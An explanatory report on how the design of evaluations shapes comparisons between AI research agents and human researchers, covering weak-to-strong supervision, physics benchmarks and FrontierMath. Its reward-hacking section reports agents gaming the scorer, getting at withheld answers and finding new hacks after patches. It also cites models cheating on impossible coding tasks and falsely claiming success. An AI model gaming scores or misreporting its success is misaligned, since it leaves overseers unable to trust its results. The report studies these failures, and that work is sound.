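# Humans and AI agents on research tasks: how evaluation design shapes the comparison

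## What a comparison of humans and agents on research tasks consists of

Researchers give AI agents and people similar problems and compare the results to find out how much scientific work AI can do. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It writes code, runs it, reads the output and chooses the next step, for hours or days, without human help. Much of this testing is on AI research, because many forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that AI systems will soon do that research. The published comparisons reach different conclusions, and some directly contradict each other.

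In the 2026 paper *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents train a strong language model using only supervision from a weaker one. The agents recovered 0.97 of the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the paper's authors recovered 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering and wrote a paper on each question. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as conference submissions and rejected both.

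Both results can be correct, because the two designs have almost nothing in common. The first problem had a score to maximize, which a program computed. The other two problems had no such score, and experts judged the results. One design compared agents with a pair of people who had a week, and the other compared them with the standard of a top conference.

### Terms

A research task is one where the person or agent doing it does not already know the answer or the best method. Examples include tuning a training method until a score rises and writing a paper on an unsettled question.

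An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the simple example of a calculator app attached to a model to improve its arithmetic. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "scaffold" only for the tools and "harness" for the software that runs the loop. Here, "scaffold" covers both, because a test scores the model and everything around it together.

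*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes two uses of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. The model wrote the two rejected papers. It also does the coding and experiments inside ScientistTwo, a research pipeline from Google whose papers human reviewers judged to be on a par with accepted conference papers. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that the comparison is not controlled, because ScientistTwo's problems came with programs that score a result and its builders ran the evaluation. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from the scaffold. Still, ScientistTwo's results show that the two rejections are not enough to conclude that the model cannot write an acceptable paper.

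The human baseline is the human performance with which an agent's result is compared. It often rests on little evidence. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, traced one claim that an image classifier outperformed humans to a study with a single human annotator. They recommend recruiting participants from outside the research team and matching the test items given to people and machines. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, developers should state how many people took part, what qualified them, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the model's.

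Wen and colleagues call a problem outcome-gradable if a fixed, automatically computed metric determines how good a solution is. A question is open-ended if no metric fixed in advance determines whether an answer is good.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, collected 15 research directions from scientists, most of them at United States national laboratories. About half of the directions were open-ended. One of these was to find out how much hardware noise a certain quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. To answer such a question, an agent must first decide which experiment to run. The line between open-ended tasks and tasks with a number to maximise is not perfectly sharp, though. Lee and colleagues had the scientists write down conditions that a good answer must meet, which makes an open question partly gradable.

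### The design and the measured advantage

Anyone who runs a comparison makes six choices: the task set, the human group and what its members may use, the budget of each side, the scoring rule, the judge who applies it, and the rule for combining several attempts into one figure. Call the whole bundle of choices d, for design. The measured advantage of the agents is

A(d) = S_agents(d) − S_humans(d)

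where S is the score of each side under that design. To get S, the evaluator scores every attempt at a task, combines the attempts by some rule (their mean, say, or their maximum) and averages over the tasks. A positive A means that the agents came out ahead.

For the first of the two opening studies, A is 0.97 − 0.23 = 0.74, in units of recovered gap. The second study gives no A in the strict sense. Reviewers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, and the only human benchmark is the score a publishable paper should reach. The study by Lee and colleagues also gives no strict A. They had nine agents write 135 papers and found none that met all the scientists' conditions. Both results compare agents with a standard and don't show how often a human team would have met it in the same circumstances.

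A is a function of d, so it has a value only for a specified d. The statement "Agents beat researchers by 0.74" omits the problem, the researchers and how long they had, and changing any of these could change the number or its sign. Omitting d is fair only if A keeps its sign across all the designs that matter to the claim, and showing this takes more than one design. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly treats a single trial of AI assistance as informative about one configuration, and says the write-up should name the people, tasks and AI system to which the finding is meant to apply.

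The choice of tasks can greatly affect the comparison. In *When AI Designs AI* (2026), agents designed machine-learning methods for six tasks, and the evaluators compared the results with the best human-designed methods. Agents matched or beat the human methods in 10 of 72 configurations. Eight of those successes came from the 12 configurations on GoEmotions, a dataset for recognising emotions in text. On the other five tasks, agents succeeded in 2 of 60 configurations. The same agents would probably have had a higher overall success rate on a benchmark with a few more tasks like GoEmotions.

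It is easy to overlook which tools the humans in a comparison may use. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build and improve AI agents, has a baseline of two people per task, with a soft limit of four hours. Those people could use Claude Code, a programming assistant, running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent also ran Opus 4.8, so the benchmark compares people assisted by the model with the model working alone. This design is reasonable and may be closer to how people now work, but its baseline is different from an unaided expert. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that many capability thresholds in policy refer to automating expert-level work without specifying whether the expert has AI help.

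A comparison can give humans and agents equal clock time, hours of labour, money or number of attempts. There is a case for each, but equal clock time no longer means equal labour once an agent can run nine copies of itself. The length of the budget matters too. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that in tests of agents from 2024 and 2025, agents did better than experts on short time budgets and worse on long ones. Some designs have no fixed budget. Lee and colleagues set no time limit, and relaunched their agents for up to five rounds because in early runs the agents often stopped before finishing the work.

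Whether a paper passes can depend on how strict the scoring rule is. Lee and colleagues report two rules. Strict grading requires a paper to pass every item on the list for a given condition, such as honesty about what the agent actually did. What they call "almost" grading requires only 90% of the items, so a paper that passes 19 of 20 would fail under strict grading but pass under this rule. Another AI agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, judged whether each item passed. A program that computes a metric leaves less room for interpretation than an AI judge or a human reviewer, but it can only be used for problems that have a metric.

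The rule for combining attempts can by itself determine whether humans or agents come out ahead. *AppSci-Bench* reports the agent's result as the mean of three successful builds. That mean falls short of the stronger of the two human attempts on most tasks, but neither side is consistently ahead when the two human attempts are taken together.

Suppose three researchers each attempt a problem once and score 45, 50 and 55 out of 100. An agent attempts it eight times and scores 20, 25, 30, 30, 35, 40, 45 and 75.

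| Rule for combining attempts | Agents | Humans | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all attempts | 37.5 | 50 | −12.5 |
| Best attempt on each side | 75 | 55 | +20 |
| Best of three on each side | 53.2 (expected) | 55 | −1.8 |

The first two rows use the same scores and differ in only one rule, but humans lead in the first and agents lead in the second. Agents gain from the change because their scores are more widely spread and because they had more attempts. The third row removes the effect of the extra attempts by using the best of three agent attempts, averaged over every possible choice of three from the eight, and the agents no longer lead.

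No single row is the correct comparison. A company has reason to care about the second row if it can run eight attempts cheaply and recognise the best one. Recognising the best takes seconds with an automatic metric, but with eight research papers it could take an expert weeks, and A does not include that labour.

### Beating, replacing and helping researchers

Readers of these studies tend to confuse three questions: whether agents beat people on a particular task under particular rules, whether agents could replace people in that kind of work, and whether people work faster with agents' help. The sign of A(d) determines the answer to only the first question, and only for the d in question.

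A claim that agents can replace humans requires an inference from results on the test tasks to the work those tasks represent. Psychologists have long known one difficulty with this inference. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* takes up Firestone's distinction between performance, which an experimenter observes, and competence, the underlying ability. The way an experimenter administers a task can hide competence in people or machines, so a low score for either may result from the test rather than a lack of ability.

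A second difficulty is that research jobs include work that few tests cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions ambiguous goals and the long wait to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. No one has a good figure for how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on raising well-specified scores, and Kirgis and colleagues concede that they do not know. If it depends mostly on raising scores, the first opening result is better evidence about replacement than the second.

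An agent that scores somewhat below a researcher, giving a negative A, might still replace people in some work if it costs a small fraction as much. If a person still has to choose the problem and check every result, even an agent with a positive A might replace nobody.

The third question, about help, concerns a different quantity altogether, and a little algebra shows how it relates to A. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, write T for the outcome when a person and an agent do a task together, Y_H for the person alone and Y_A for the agent alone. The team's average gains over the two alternatives are

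Δ_H = E[T − Y_H] and Δ_A = E[T − Y_A]

where E is the average over tasks. Subtract the second from the first and T drops out:

Δ_H − Δ_A = E[Y_A − Y_H]

The right-hand side is the measured advantage A, provided that all three arrangements are tested on the same tasks and scored the same way. A therefore gives the difference between the two gains, but not the size of either gain. If A is 10 points, the team may beat the person by 15 and the agent by 5, in which case the team is worth keeping. The team may instead beat the person by 4 and trail the agent by 6, in which case the person is lowering the score.

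In all six clinical settings that Khosravi and Huo reanalysed, clinicians with AI help did better than clinicians alone but worse than the model alone. On a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, humans and AI working together did better than either alone. In this notation, the human baseline of *AppSci-Bench* is a T, so its comparison estimates −Δ_A and does not measure A itself.

Speed is hard to measure when developers choose which tasks to submit. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, ran an experiment in which experienced open-source developers submitted tasks and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In a second round, begun that August, returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals include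 zero. METR considers the later figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the speedup. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and AI was likely to help most on those tasks.

Asking people directly avoids that problem but relies on their own estimates, which may be wrong. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026 as it would have been without AI. METR staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, possibly because they had in mind earlier findings that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

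## Choosing the problem: tasks that a metric can score

Outcome-gradable problems are appealing for comparing people with machines because a program gives the same submission the same score whoever wrote it. Scoring also takes few resources, and another laboratory can repeat the test on later models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose their ten problems partly because public benchmarks already measured them.

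The same properties help agents. An agent can hill-climb day and night, changing something, training a model, reading the score and trying again. Researchers hill-climb too, but a person can follow only a few experiments at once, and much of a good researcher's skill lies in knowing which experiments to skip. That skill matters less when experiments take few resources and a program scores each one. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the weak-to-strong study for general readers, agents might make up for their lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas will work, by testing a large number of ideas.

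An evaluator who picks a problem because it is easy to grade can therefore favour agents without meaning to. The size of this advantage depends on details of the set-up, and Wen and colleagues published most of these details for their own evaluation.

### The weak-to-strong problem

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Many expect that people will have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and they study this problem on a small scale by having a weak language model supervise a strong one. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes the original version, by Burns and colleagues, as using three models. The weak supervisor is a small model that has learned a task and labels new examples, with some mistakes. The strong student is a larger model trained on those labels. The strong ceiling is another copy of the larger model, trained on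 the correct labels.

A student that merely imitated its teacher would imitate the mistakes as well. A good training method gets the student past its teacher by drawing on what the larger model already knows. Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far past:

PGR = (P_student − P_weak) / (P_ceiling − P_weak)

where P is a model's performance on the test questions. PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as a model trained on correct labels. A student that ends up worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

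Suppose the teacher answers 60% of the test questions correctly and the ceiling model 80%. A method that brings the student to 64.6% recovers 4.6 of the 20 percentage points between them, a PGR of 0.23. A method that brings it to 79.4% recovers 19.4 points, a PGR of 0.97. The accuracies are invented, but the PGRs are from the study, where the human authors reached 0.23 and the agents 0.97. In this example, the difference of 0.74 would be 14.8 percentage points of accuracy.

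Evaluators who want a stable PGR need two models that are far apart in accuracy. If the ceiling model scored only 64%, a PGR advantage of 0.74 would equal about 3 points of accuracy. A one-point error in measuring the student would then shift its PGR by 0.25, compared with 0.05 in the first example.

### How the authors picked models and data

Wen and colleagues chose two open models from the Qwen family, with half a billion and four billion parameters. Their performance differed widely, and the smaller model did better than chance on the test tasks. Both were small enough that each training run took less than two hours. An agent could therefore complete at least 400 runs in 800 hours, even one after another, and get scores far more often than someone whose experiments each take a month.

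The paper introduces three sets of yes-or-no tasks. In the chat set, the model judges which of two replies is better. In the other two, it judges whether a solution to a maths problem or a piece of code is correct. Each set has one test drawn from the same kind of material as the training data and another from different or harder material.

Most existing methods reached a PGR of only about 0.2 on these tasks. A low starting point makes sense, because a problem that known methods had nearly solved could not separate good researchers from poor ones. But the starting point also limits how large a lead can be measured. With the human result at 0.23, agents could lead by 0.77 before matching the ceiling model. If the human result had been 0.9, they could hardly have led by more than 0.1.

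The researchers took care to keep shortcuts out of the data. For example, they checked that a model could not solve the tasks from memory, and they balanced right and wrong code at every level of difficulty so that difficulty did not indicate whether the code was right. The agents still found shortcuts on the maths and coding sets, and got high scores without using the weak teacher or the strong model's abilities. The researchers therefore ran the contest only on the chat data and used maths and code to check whether the resulting methods worked elsewhere.

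Dropping those two sets probably lowered the agents' headline score. The 0.74 comes from one dataset out of three, which the authors chose because it had been the hardest for their agents. A typical outcome-gradable problem will not have been selected for difficulty in this way.

### Nine agents and two authors

The two authors on the human side spent their seven days on four methods from earlier papers. The simplest trains the student on all the teacher's labels, and a variant uses only the labels the teacher is confident about. The third draws out the strong model's own judgements without labels, and the fourth trains the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge better. Their best result was a PGR of 0.23.

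The agents were nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and sent predictions to a remote server that returned a PGR. They posted findings to a shared forum and could reuse one another's code. After five days and 800 combined hours of work, they reached a PGR of 0.97. Computing and model calls cost about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked.

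The agents and the two human researchers worked under different conditions. The agents received the authors' code for the existing methods, and Anthropic describes their five days as "further" days, starting from the human baseline. They were free to invent methods, while the researchers spent their week improving known ones. The nine agents also made far more attempts than two people can make in a week. So 0.74 is a fair measure of what the agents added to the tuned state of the art, but weaker evidence about what the same two researchers would have reached with more time and the freedom to invent methods.

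People also contributed to the agents' results by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internal workings) or reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, and Anthropic puts their final PGR at almost three times the human baseline, which is a little under 0.7, or an advantage of about 0.46. The directions thus account for more than a third of the 0.74 advantage. In early trials, agents did worse with more detailed instructions that made them follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing.

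The methods look like research. One method, which reached a PGR of 0.78, treats the teacher's labels as noisy measurements. It estimates how likely each label is to be right and combines that estimate with the strong model's own guess. It then trains the student on the result and repeats the cycle with the improved student. Another method, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps the examples whose labels fit the way the strong model already groups similar texts. The authors found this second method alien and had expected several of the successful directions to fail. They had also feared that agents would raise the score by adding more and more tricks, but the methods grew more complex only in the early stage, and later gains came with little added complexity.

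### Reward hacking

An agent that optimises a score will sometimes raise it in a way unrelated to the problem. Some agents in the study exploited accidental regularities in the data, and others repeatedly kept whichever training run happened to score well. A few obtained information about the correct answers that the design was meant to withhold. None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic states that the researchers detected and disqualified the hacked entries.

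The agents could submit as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge made hacking worse. They found that a limit helped only when it was extremely tight, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and still hacked. A limit of ten would also have removed most of the feedback that lets agents hill-climb and do well on these problems.

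Reward hacking threatens the comparison because it is unlikely to affect both sides equally. Let h be the part of a side's score that comes from hacking. The measured advantage is then too high by

h_agents − h_humans

Two authors who are tuning published methods to learn whether they work have no reason to game their own test, so h_humans is probably close to zero. Disqualifying noticed hacks lowers h_agents, but it can't show that no hacks remain. It also depends on human judgement, because the scoring program gave hacked entries high marks and a person had to decide that they did not count.

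Even when submissions are honest, if agents submit hundreds of versions and keep the one with the highest test score, some of that score is luck. The paper concedes that its test set had in effect become a validation set, which developers use to choose between methods. It calls the data "held-out" because no model trained on it, but the data helped determine which method was chosen, so the 0.97 is not a held-out result in the strict sense.

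Testing on somewhat different data did not solve this. On maths and code, methods that exploited patterns in the dataset also did well on the test drawn from different material, presumably because it contained the same patterns. The paper therefore recommends trying the agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

### Transfer to maths, code and a production model

The researchers followed their own advice by testing two methods that the agents had developed on the chat data on maths and code. They allowed themselves to adjust the settings for each task but not to change the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse than its teacher on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which are much poorer for code than for maths.

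The maths result is the best evidence that the agents found a real improvement, since a method that only fitted quirks of the chat data would be unlikely to recover 94% of the gap on another task. The code result, 0.47, is more modest. Anthropic describes it as double the human baseline, so the agents' advantage was roughly 0.24, about a third of their advantage on chat.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's production training system. Their best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this method the agents' "most effective", but Wen and colleagues call it only one of the top performers. They identify it as the method that treats labels as noisy measurements, which had a PGR of 0.78. Nobody has reported a production trial of the method that scored 0.97.

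The null result has several possible explanations. The method requires the base model to have clear preferences of its own between two replies, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that they elicited the preferences poorly, because they asked the model for a one-letter answer without letting it reason first, but they have not tested this. They also accept another explanation, that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with. The choice of small models makes some of this unavoidable. Research directions that relied on reinforcement learning mostly failed in the contest because the models were too limited, though they might work on larger ones.

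### From a score of 0.97 to practical automated research

Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research is "already practical" on outcome-gradable problems. That restriction is easy to forget. Their conclusion needs five premises, and the broader claim that automated research is practical needs the same five and a sixth.

1. PGR measures progress on weak-to-strong supervision.
2. The agents reached a much higher PGR than researchers did.
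3. The difference comes from better methods and not from quirks of the data or the scoring.
4. The agents' work costs little enough to be worth buying.
5. Other outcome-gradable problems are like this one.
6. Outcome-gradable problems make up most of research, or solving them opens up the rest.

PGR is a reasonable measure as long as someone has the correct labels, because the ceiling model is trained on them. People supervising a system that knows more than they do will not have those labels, so they cannot compute a PGR. The score therefore measures progress on the small-scale substitute, and whether that progress carries over to the real problem must be judged separately.

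The agents clearly scored higher, although the people were tuning known methods. The transfer to maths supports the claim that the agents' methods are better, but the code result and the production trial show that this depends on the setting. The $18,000 cost is low for a result of this kind. It excludes the work of building three datasets, closing loopholes and checking for hacks, but a team that reused the environment would not have to repeat all of that.

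The weakest of the five assumptions is that other gradable problems are similar, because the study ran its contest on only one problem and one dataset. In *When AI Designs AI*, most of the agents' successes came from one task out of six, which is a reason to doubt the assumption. A metric makes hill-climbing possible, but it doesn't guarantee that agents can find improvements. The case for "already practical" would be much stronger with tests on a dozen problems chosen before anyone saw how agents did on them.

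Anthropic does not claim that outcome-gradable problems represent research in general. It writes that the result is "certainly not a sign" that current models are general-purpose alignment scientists, and that the team deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. It adds that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat. Anthropic hopes that agents can help with those problems indirectly. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked in every field, developers could use it to train agents to judge work that has no metric. This depends on transfer, for which the evidence so far is mixed.

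### Research that is hard to supervise

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute object to relying on agents for the remaining work. They place research tasks on a range from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, and experts agree on whether an answer is right. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, but some are still easy to supervise. For example, it is hard to define what makes a picture show a bus, but anyone can check whether it does. The objection concerns fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

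Bowkis and colleagues' main example is the judgement that an AI system is safe to release. Developers can't test this by releasing a system that might be dangerous, so they have to measure substitutes, such as its honesty in staged tests, and then someone must decide what the measurements imply. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make mistakes at this step that people will miss. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers may not know what to look for. And if ten papers by copies of one model agree, they may all share the same false assumption. In most of science a later experiment would expose the error, but here it might be discovered only after a developer had released a dangerous system.

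None of this contradicts the 0.97. Bowkis and colleagues cite the weak-to-strong study as an example of an early stage of automation, in which agents optimise a metric while people do most of the fuzzy work that the conclusions depend on. The study's details support this. People had the idea of using a weak model and a strong model as a substitute for human supervision, devised PGR, built the datasets, decided which high scores were illegitimate and interpreted the failed production trial. Burns and colleagues had done the most inventive part of this work years before the comparison began, so neither side's score includes it.

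There is little direct evidence for the objection, though. Bowkis and colleagues cite coding tasks that the testers had made impossible, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These rates come from tasks with no honest solution, and Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Human research contains undetected errors too. To show that agents' errors are harder to detect, someone would have to plant or find errors in both human and agent work and count how many of each reviewers miss. As one test, Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the records of finished projects and comparing how agents and people continue them. Kirgis and colleagues do something similar in their shadow evaluations, in which researchers grade an agent's answer to the question in their own unpublished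 paper.

Bowkis and colleagues also argue that research to make models more capable usually has targets that are easy to measure, while alignment research has fewer of them. A team working on capabilities can train a model, run a benchmark, change the training and repeat. If this is right, the weak-to-strong result, like other contests on outcome-gradable problems, is a better guide to how well agents would improve AI systems than to how well they would make them safe, even though the problem came from alignment.

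### One model on two kinds of physics problem

In 2026, two groups tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on physics work, both calculations with a definite answer and projects that take months. Both groups ran the model in the company's Codex agent software at the maximum effort setting.

For the calculations in *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked experts in theoretical physics for problems related to current research whose answers were easy to verify, hard to guess and impossible to look up. They call the resulting 50 problems "turn-the-crank" problems because solving one means applying known techniques to extend an existing result. Many contributors changed a calculation from one of their own recent papers. One such paper calculated a quantity for a black hole model in five dimensions, and the new problem was to calculate the same quantity in four. One of that paper's authors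 needed about a day to redo the calculation.

The requirements exclude much of physics. Problems needed a checkable answer, and experts could not contribute results they intended to publish soon. However, the group did not reject problems for being solvable by agents, and it wanted the set to represent the calculations physicists do in research. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web search, at a cost of under $3 per problem, and 46 without it.

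Those scores come from one run, so a repeat could differ by a problem or two. Chandra and colleagues also note that some contributors had used AI tools on their problems, so answers may have leaked. The scores also depended on the answer key, which contained errors. The group at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, until the experts rechecked their solutions and found that the model had been right.

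In *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), 42 physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks in theoretical, computational and experimental physics. The agent gets a brief like one a lab head might give at the start of a project, with no method specified. It has to read the literature, plan and carry out the work, and submit both numerical results and a paper.

You et al. report two pass rates. An attempt earns a deterministic pass if its numerical results pass every automatic test. It earns an overall pass if, in addition, another AI agent judges that it meets every criterion the task's author marked as essential. Each rate comes in two versions. Pass@1 is the average pass rate over three attempts at each task, and Pass@3 is the share of tasks on which at least one of the three attempts succeeded. The calculation scores come from single attempts, so Pass@1 is the version to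 compare them with.

| Test | What an attempt must get right | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues, with web search | The final answer | 98% |
| Chandra and colleagues, without web search | The final answer | 92% |
| You and colleagues, deterministic Pass@1 | Every automatic test of the numbers | 39.3% |
| You and colleagues, overall Pass@1 | The same tests and every essential criterion | 23.2% |

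The 98% and 39.3% figures are the most comparable because both count only numerical answers, although the projects come from a wider range of physics. Requiring an acceptable paper as well lowers the score by another 16 points. GPT-6 Astra passed 30.4% of the tasks overall at least once in three attempts. The best agent on this benchmark was Claude Opus 5.5, with an overall Pass@1 of 27.4%.

A project needs several correct numbers, while most of the calculations need one or two. This would lower the pass rate but probably isn't the main cause of the difference. At 98% reliability per answer, a task would need about 46 independent answers before the chance of getting them all right fell to 39%. Faulty grading also explains little of the difference. When physicists reviewed all 168 attempts by GPT-6 Astra at a slightly lower effort setting, they found nine that had been wrongly marked as failures,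 and correcting these raised the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%.

The same review points to what the calculation problems leave out. Reviewers found insufficiently rigorous reasoning in 48% of the failed attempts, poor physical intuition in 34% and weak use of the literature in 27%, with some attempts showing more than one fault. These faults, rather than plain mistakes in physics, were the main problem. In a typical case, an agent checked its result with a test that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the check could never fail. This fits with Chandra and colleagues' observation that a theoretical physicist has to choose a theory, ask a good question of it and turn that question into something calculable before there is a problem of the kind they collected.

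Neither test had people attempt its tasks. Chandra and colleagues only estimate that a leading expert would need a day or less for a typical problem among their 50. You and colleagues graded the physicists' own papers and manuscripts for 33 of the tasks, and these scored 96.2% on average. These scores help check whether the criteria are sensible, but they are not a human baseline, because the physicists had written the criteria around their own work and had much more time than the agents. The physicists reported more than 8,000 hours on the original projects, or over 140 hours each on average, while the agents had ten hours per attempt.

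The fall from 98% to 23% is therefore in S_agents, and the measured advantage could have moved in either direction. A physicist with ten hours for someone else's 140-hour project might well pass fewer than 23% of these tasks.

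## Recruited researchers as the human baseline

The most direct way to get S_humans, the human half of the measured advantage, is to recruit people and give them the tasks. For those physics projects, that would mean hiring physicists and seeing how many each one passes in ten hours. This is slow and expensive, and according to *AppSci-Bench*, few agent benchmarks include any human baseline.

### The terms on which people take part

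The evaluator has to decide how expert the participants must be, what to pay them, how long they get and which tools they may use. Practice and feedback are easier to overlook. Participants may lose points because the format is unfamiliar rather than because the problem is hard. They can also improve a first attempt if they learn how it scored, and this kind of revision is a large part of research.

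Evaluators neglected these decisions in some older tests of language understanding. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) re-examined the human scores on SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. The best models had outscored people on six. Most of the people were crowdworkers, who do small paid jobs online. Their pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour and was unreported for some tasks. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of the models' lead.

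People and models also answered different sets of questions. On six tasks, people answered a random sample of 100 questions, which in one case was 3% of the questions the models answered. A sample this small gives a noisy score, although random sampling is not unfair in itself. If people get about 90% of 100 questions right, chance alone can move their score by six points in either direction. On the task with the 3% sample, the best model listed led people by 3.4 points.

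Declerck and colleagues concluded that nobody had real evidence that these models were superhuman, and that such flawed comparisons could not show that people were still better either. Evaluators who recruit people carelessly therefore learn little from the comparison, whatever the result.

### The average person, the best person and everyone together

When several people take the test, the evaluator must also decide how to combine their results into a single human score. SuperGLUE averaged individual scores on one task and scored the majority vote of five people on others. A majority vote tends to score higher because people rarely make the same careless mistakes.

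Majority votes are less useful for very hard problems, where most people have no answer at all. Suppose n teams attempt Q questions, and write C_i for the set of questions that team i answers correctly. Three human scores are then possible:

- average = (|C_1| + … + |C_n|) / (nQ)
- best = the largest |C_i| / Q
- pooled = |C_1 ∪ … ∪ C_n| / Q

where |C_i| is the number of questions in the set. The pooled score counts a question as solved if at least one team solved it.

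Suppose two teams attempt the same 20 questions. One solves four and the other five, including one that both solve. Their average score is 22.5%, the better team's score is 25%, and their pooled score, which counts every question that at least one team solved, is 40%. A model that solved six questions, or 30%, would score above the average and the better team but below the pooled score.

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 contest between human teams and OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then the state of the art on FrontierMath. The problems in this mathematics benchmark range from upper-undergraduate level to ones that even Fields medallists find challenging. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gathered about forty subject experts and exceptional mathematics undergraduates at MIT. They formed eight teams of four or five, and each team had 4.5 hours and internet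 access to solve 23 questions. The model did better than the average team but worse than the eight teams combined.

Whether the model outperforms the humans depends on which human score it is compared with. An employer can use the average score to estimate how one team would perform. The pooled score is closer to what a whole community of mathematicians can do, because mathematicians specialise and a team with no number theorist will probably miss the number theory questions. A model's training data has no such gaps, so part of its lead over the average team may come from breadth of knowledge.

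But the pooled score also depends on how many teams the evaluator invites. Adding a team can raise the pooled score but never lower it, whereas it doesn't systematically change the average. Every FrontierMath problem has an author who knows the answer, so a pool of all the world's mathematicians would score close to 100%. A model compared with a pool of eight teams should at least get eight attempts, pooled in the same way.

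The time limit probably held the teams back too, as it left little time for a problem that would challenge a Fields medallist. A team of five had 22.5 person-hours for 23 questions, or just under an hour per question, and a team of four had about 47 minutes per question.

### Thirty ideas from 28 safety researchers

Most research problems have no answer key, and people usually need many attempts to solve them. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) compared agents with recruited researchers on one such problem, which was to devise a training method that makes a small language model misbehave less.

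The study covers ten kinds of misbehaviour, or alignment failures:

- sycophancy, which means caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth
- deception, stating something the model privately knows to be false when someone pressures it
- jailbreaks, complying with a harmful request that someone has disguised to get past the model's safety training
- prompt injection, following instructions that someone has hidden in a document or tool output
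- power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty

For each failure, the researchers picked a target model and three to five public benchmarks that measure the failure in different ways. Each target was an open model with two to seven billion parameters.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature, and then a team of five worked on that failure in parallel. Each agent read the survey and the team's results so far, searched the web and chose a method. It wrote the method up as a short paper before seeing any results for it. If a monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model, and the result went to a forum and leaderboard that all five agents could read.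 Then the agent started again. A team continued for up to 48 hours or until its scores stopped improving, and a typical team tested between 150 and 220 methods.

To prevent obvious shortcuts, the rules barred agents from training the target model on their own answers or those of any stronger model, and from using benchmark data in any form. The agents also never saw the test questions.

Chen and colleagues recruited the human researchers through Surge AI, a company that supplies expert workers. Participants needed at least a year of technical AI safety research and a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The 28 who took part had 2.5 years of experience on average and earned $150 an hour. Each chose the failure they felt most confident about and could submit one to three ideas, with up to eight hours for each. Together they produced 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures.

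Participants submitted each idea as a written proposal through a web form. The proposal had to specify the training objective, the data sources and how to generate the training examples, under the same rules that applied to the agents. Participants could consult the full rules, the list of benchmarks and worked examples while they wrote. After automated checks for completeness and originality, a second expert reviewed each proposal for technical soundness and could ask for fixes or reject it. If the reviewer rejected an idea, a new participant took the slot. Chen and colleagues then implemented the accepted ideas themselves, trained the target model three times with different random seeds and scored the results.

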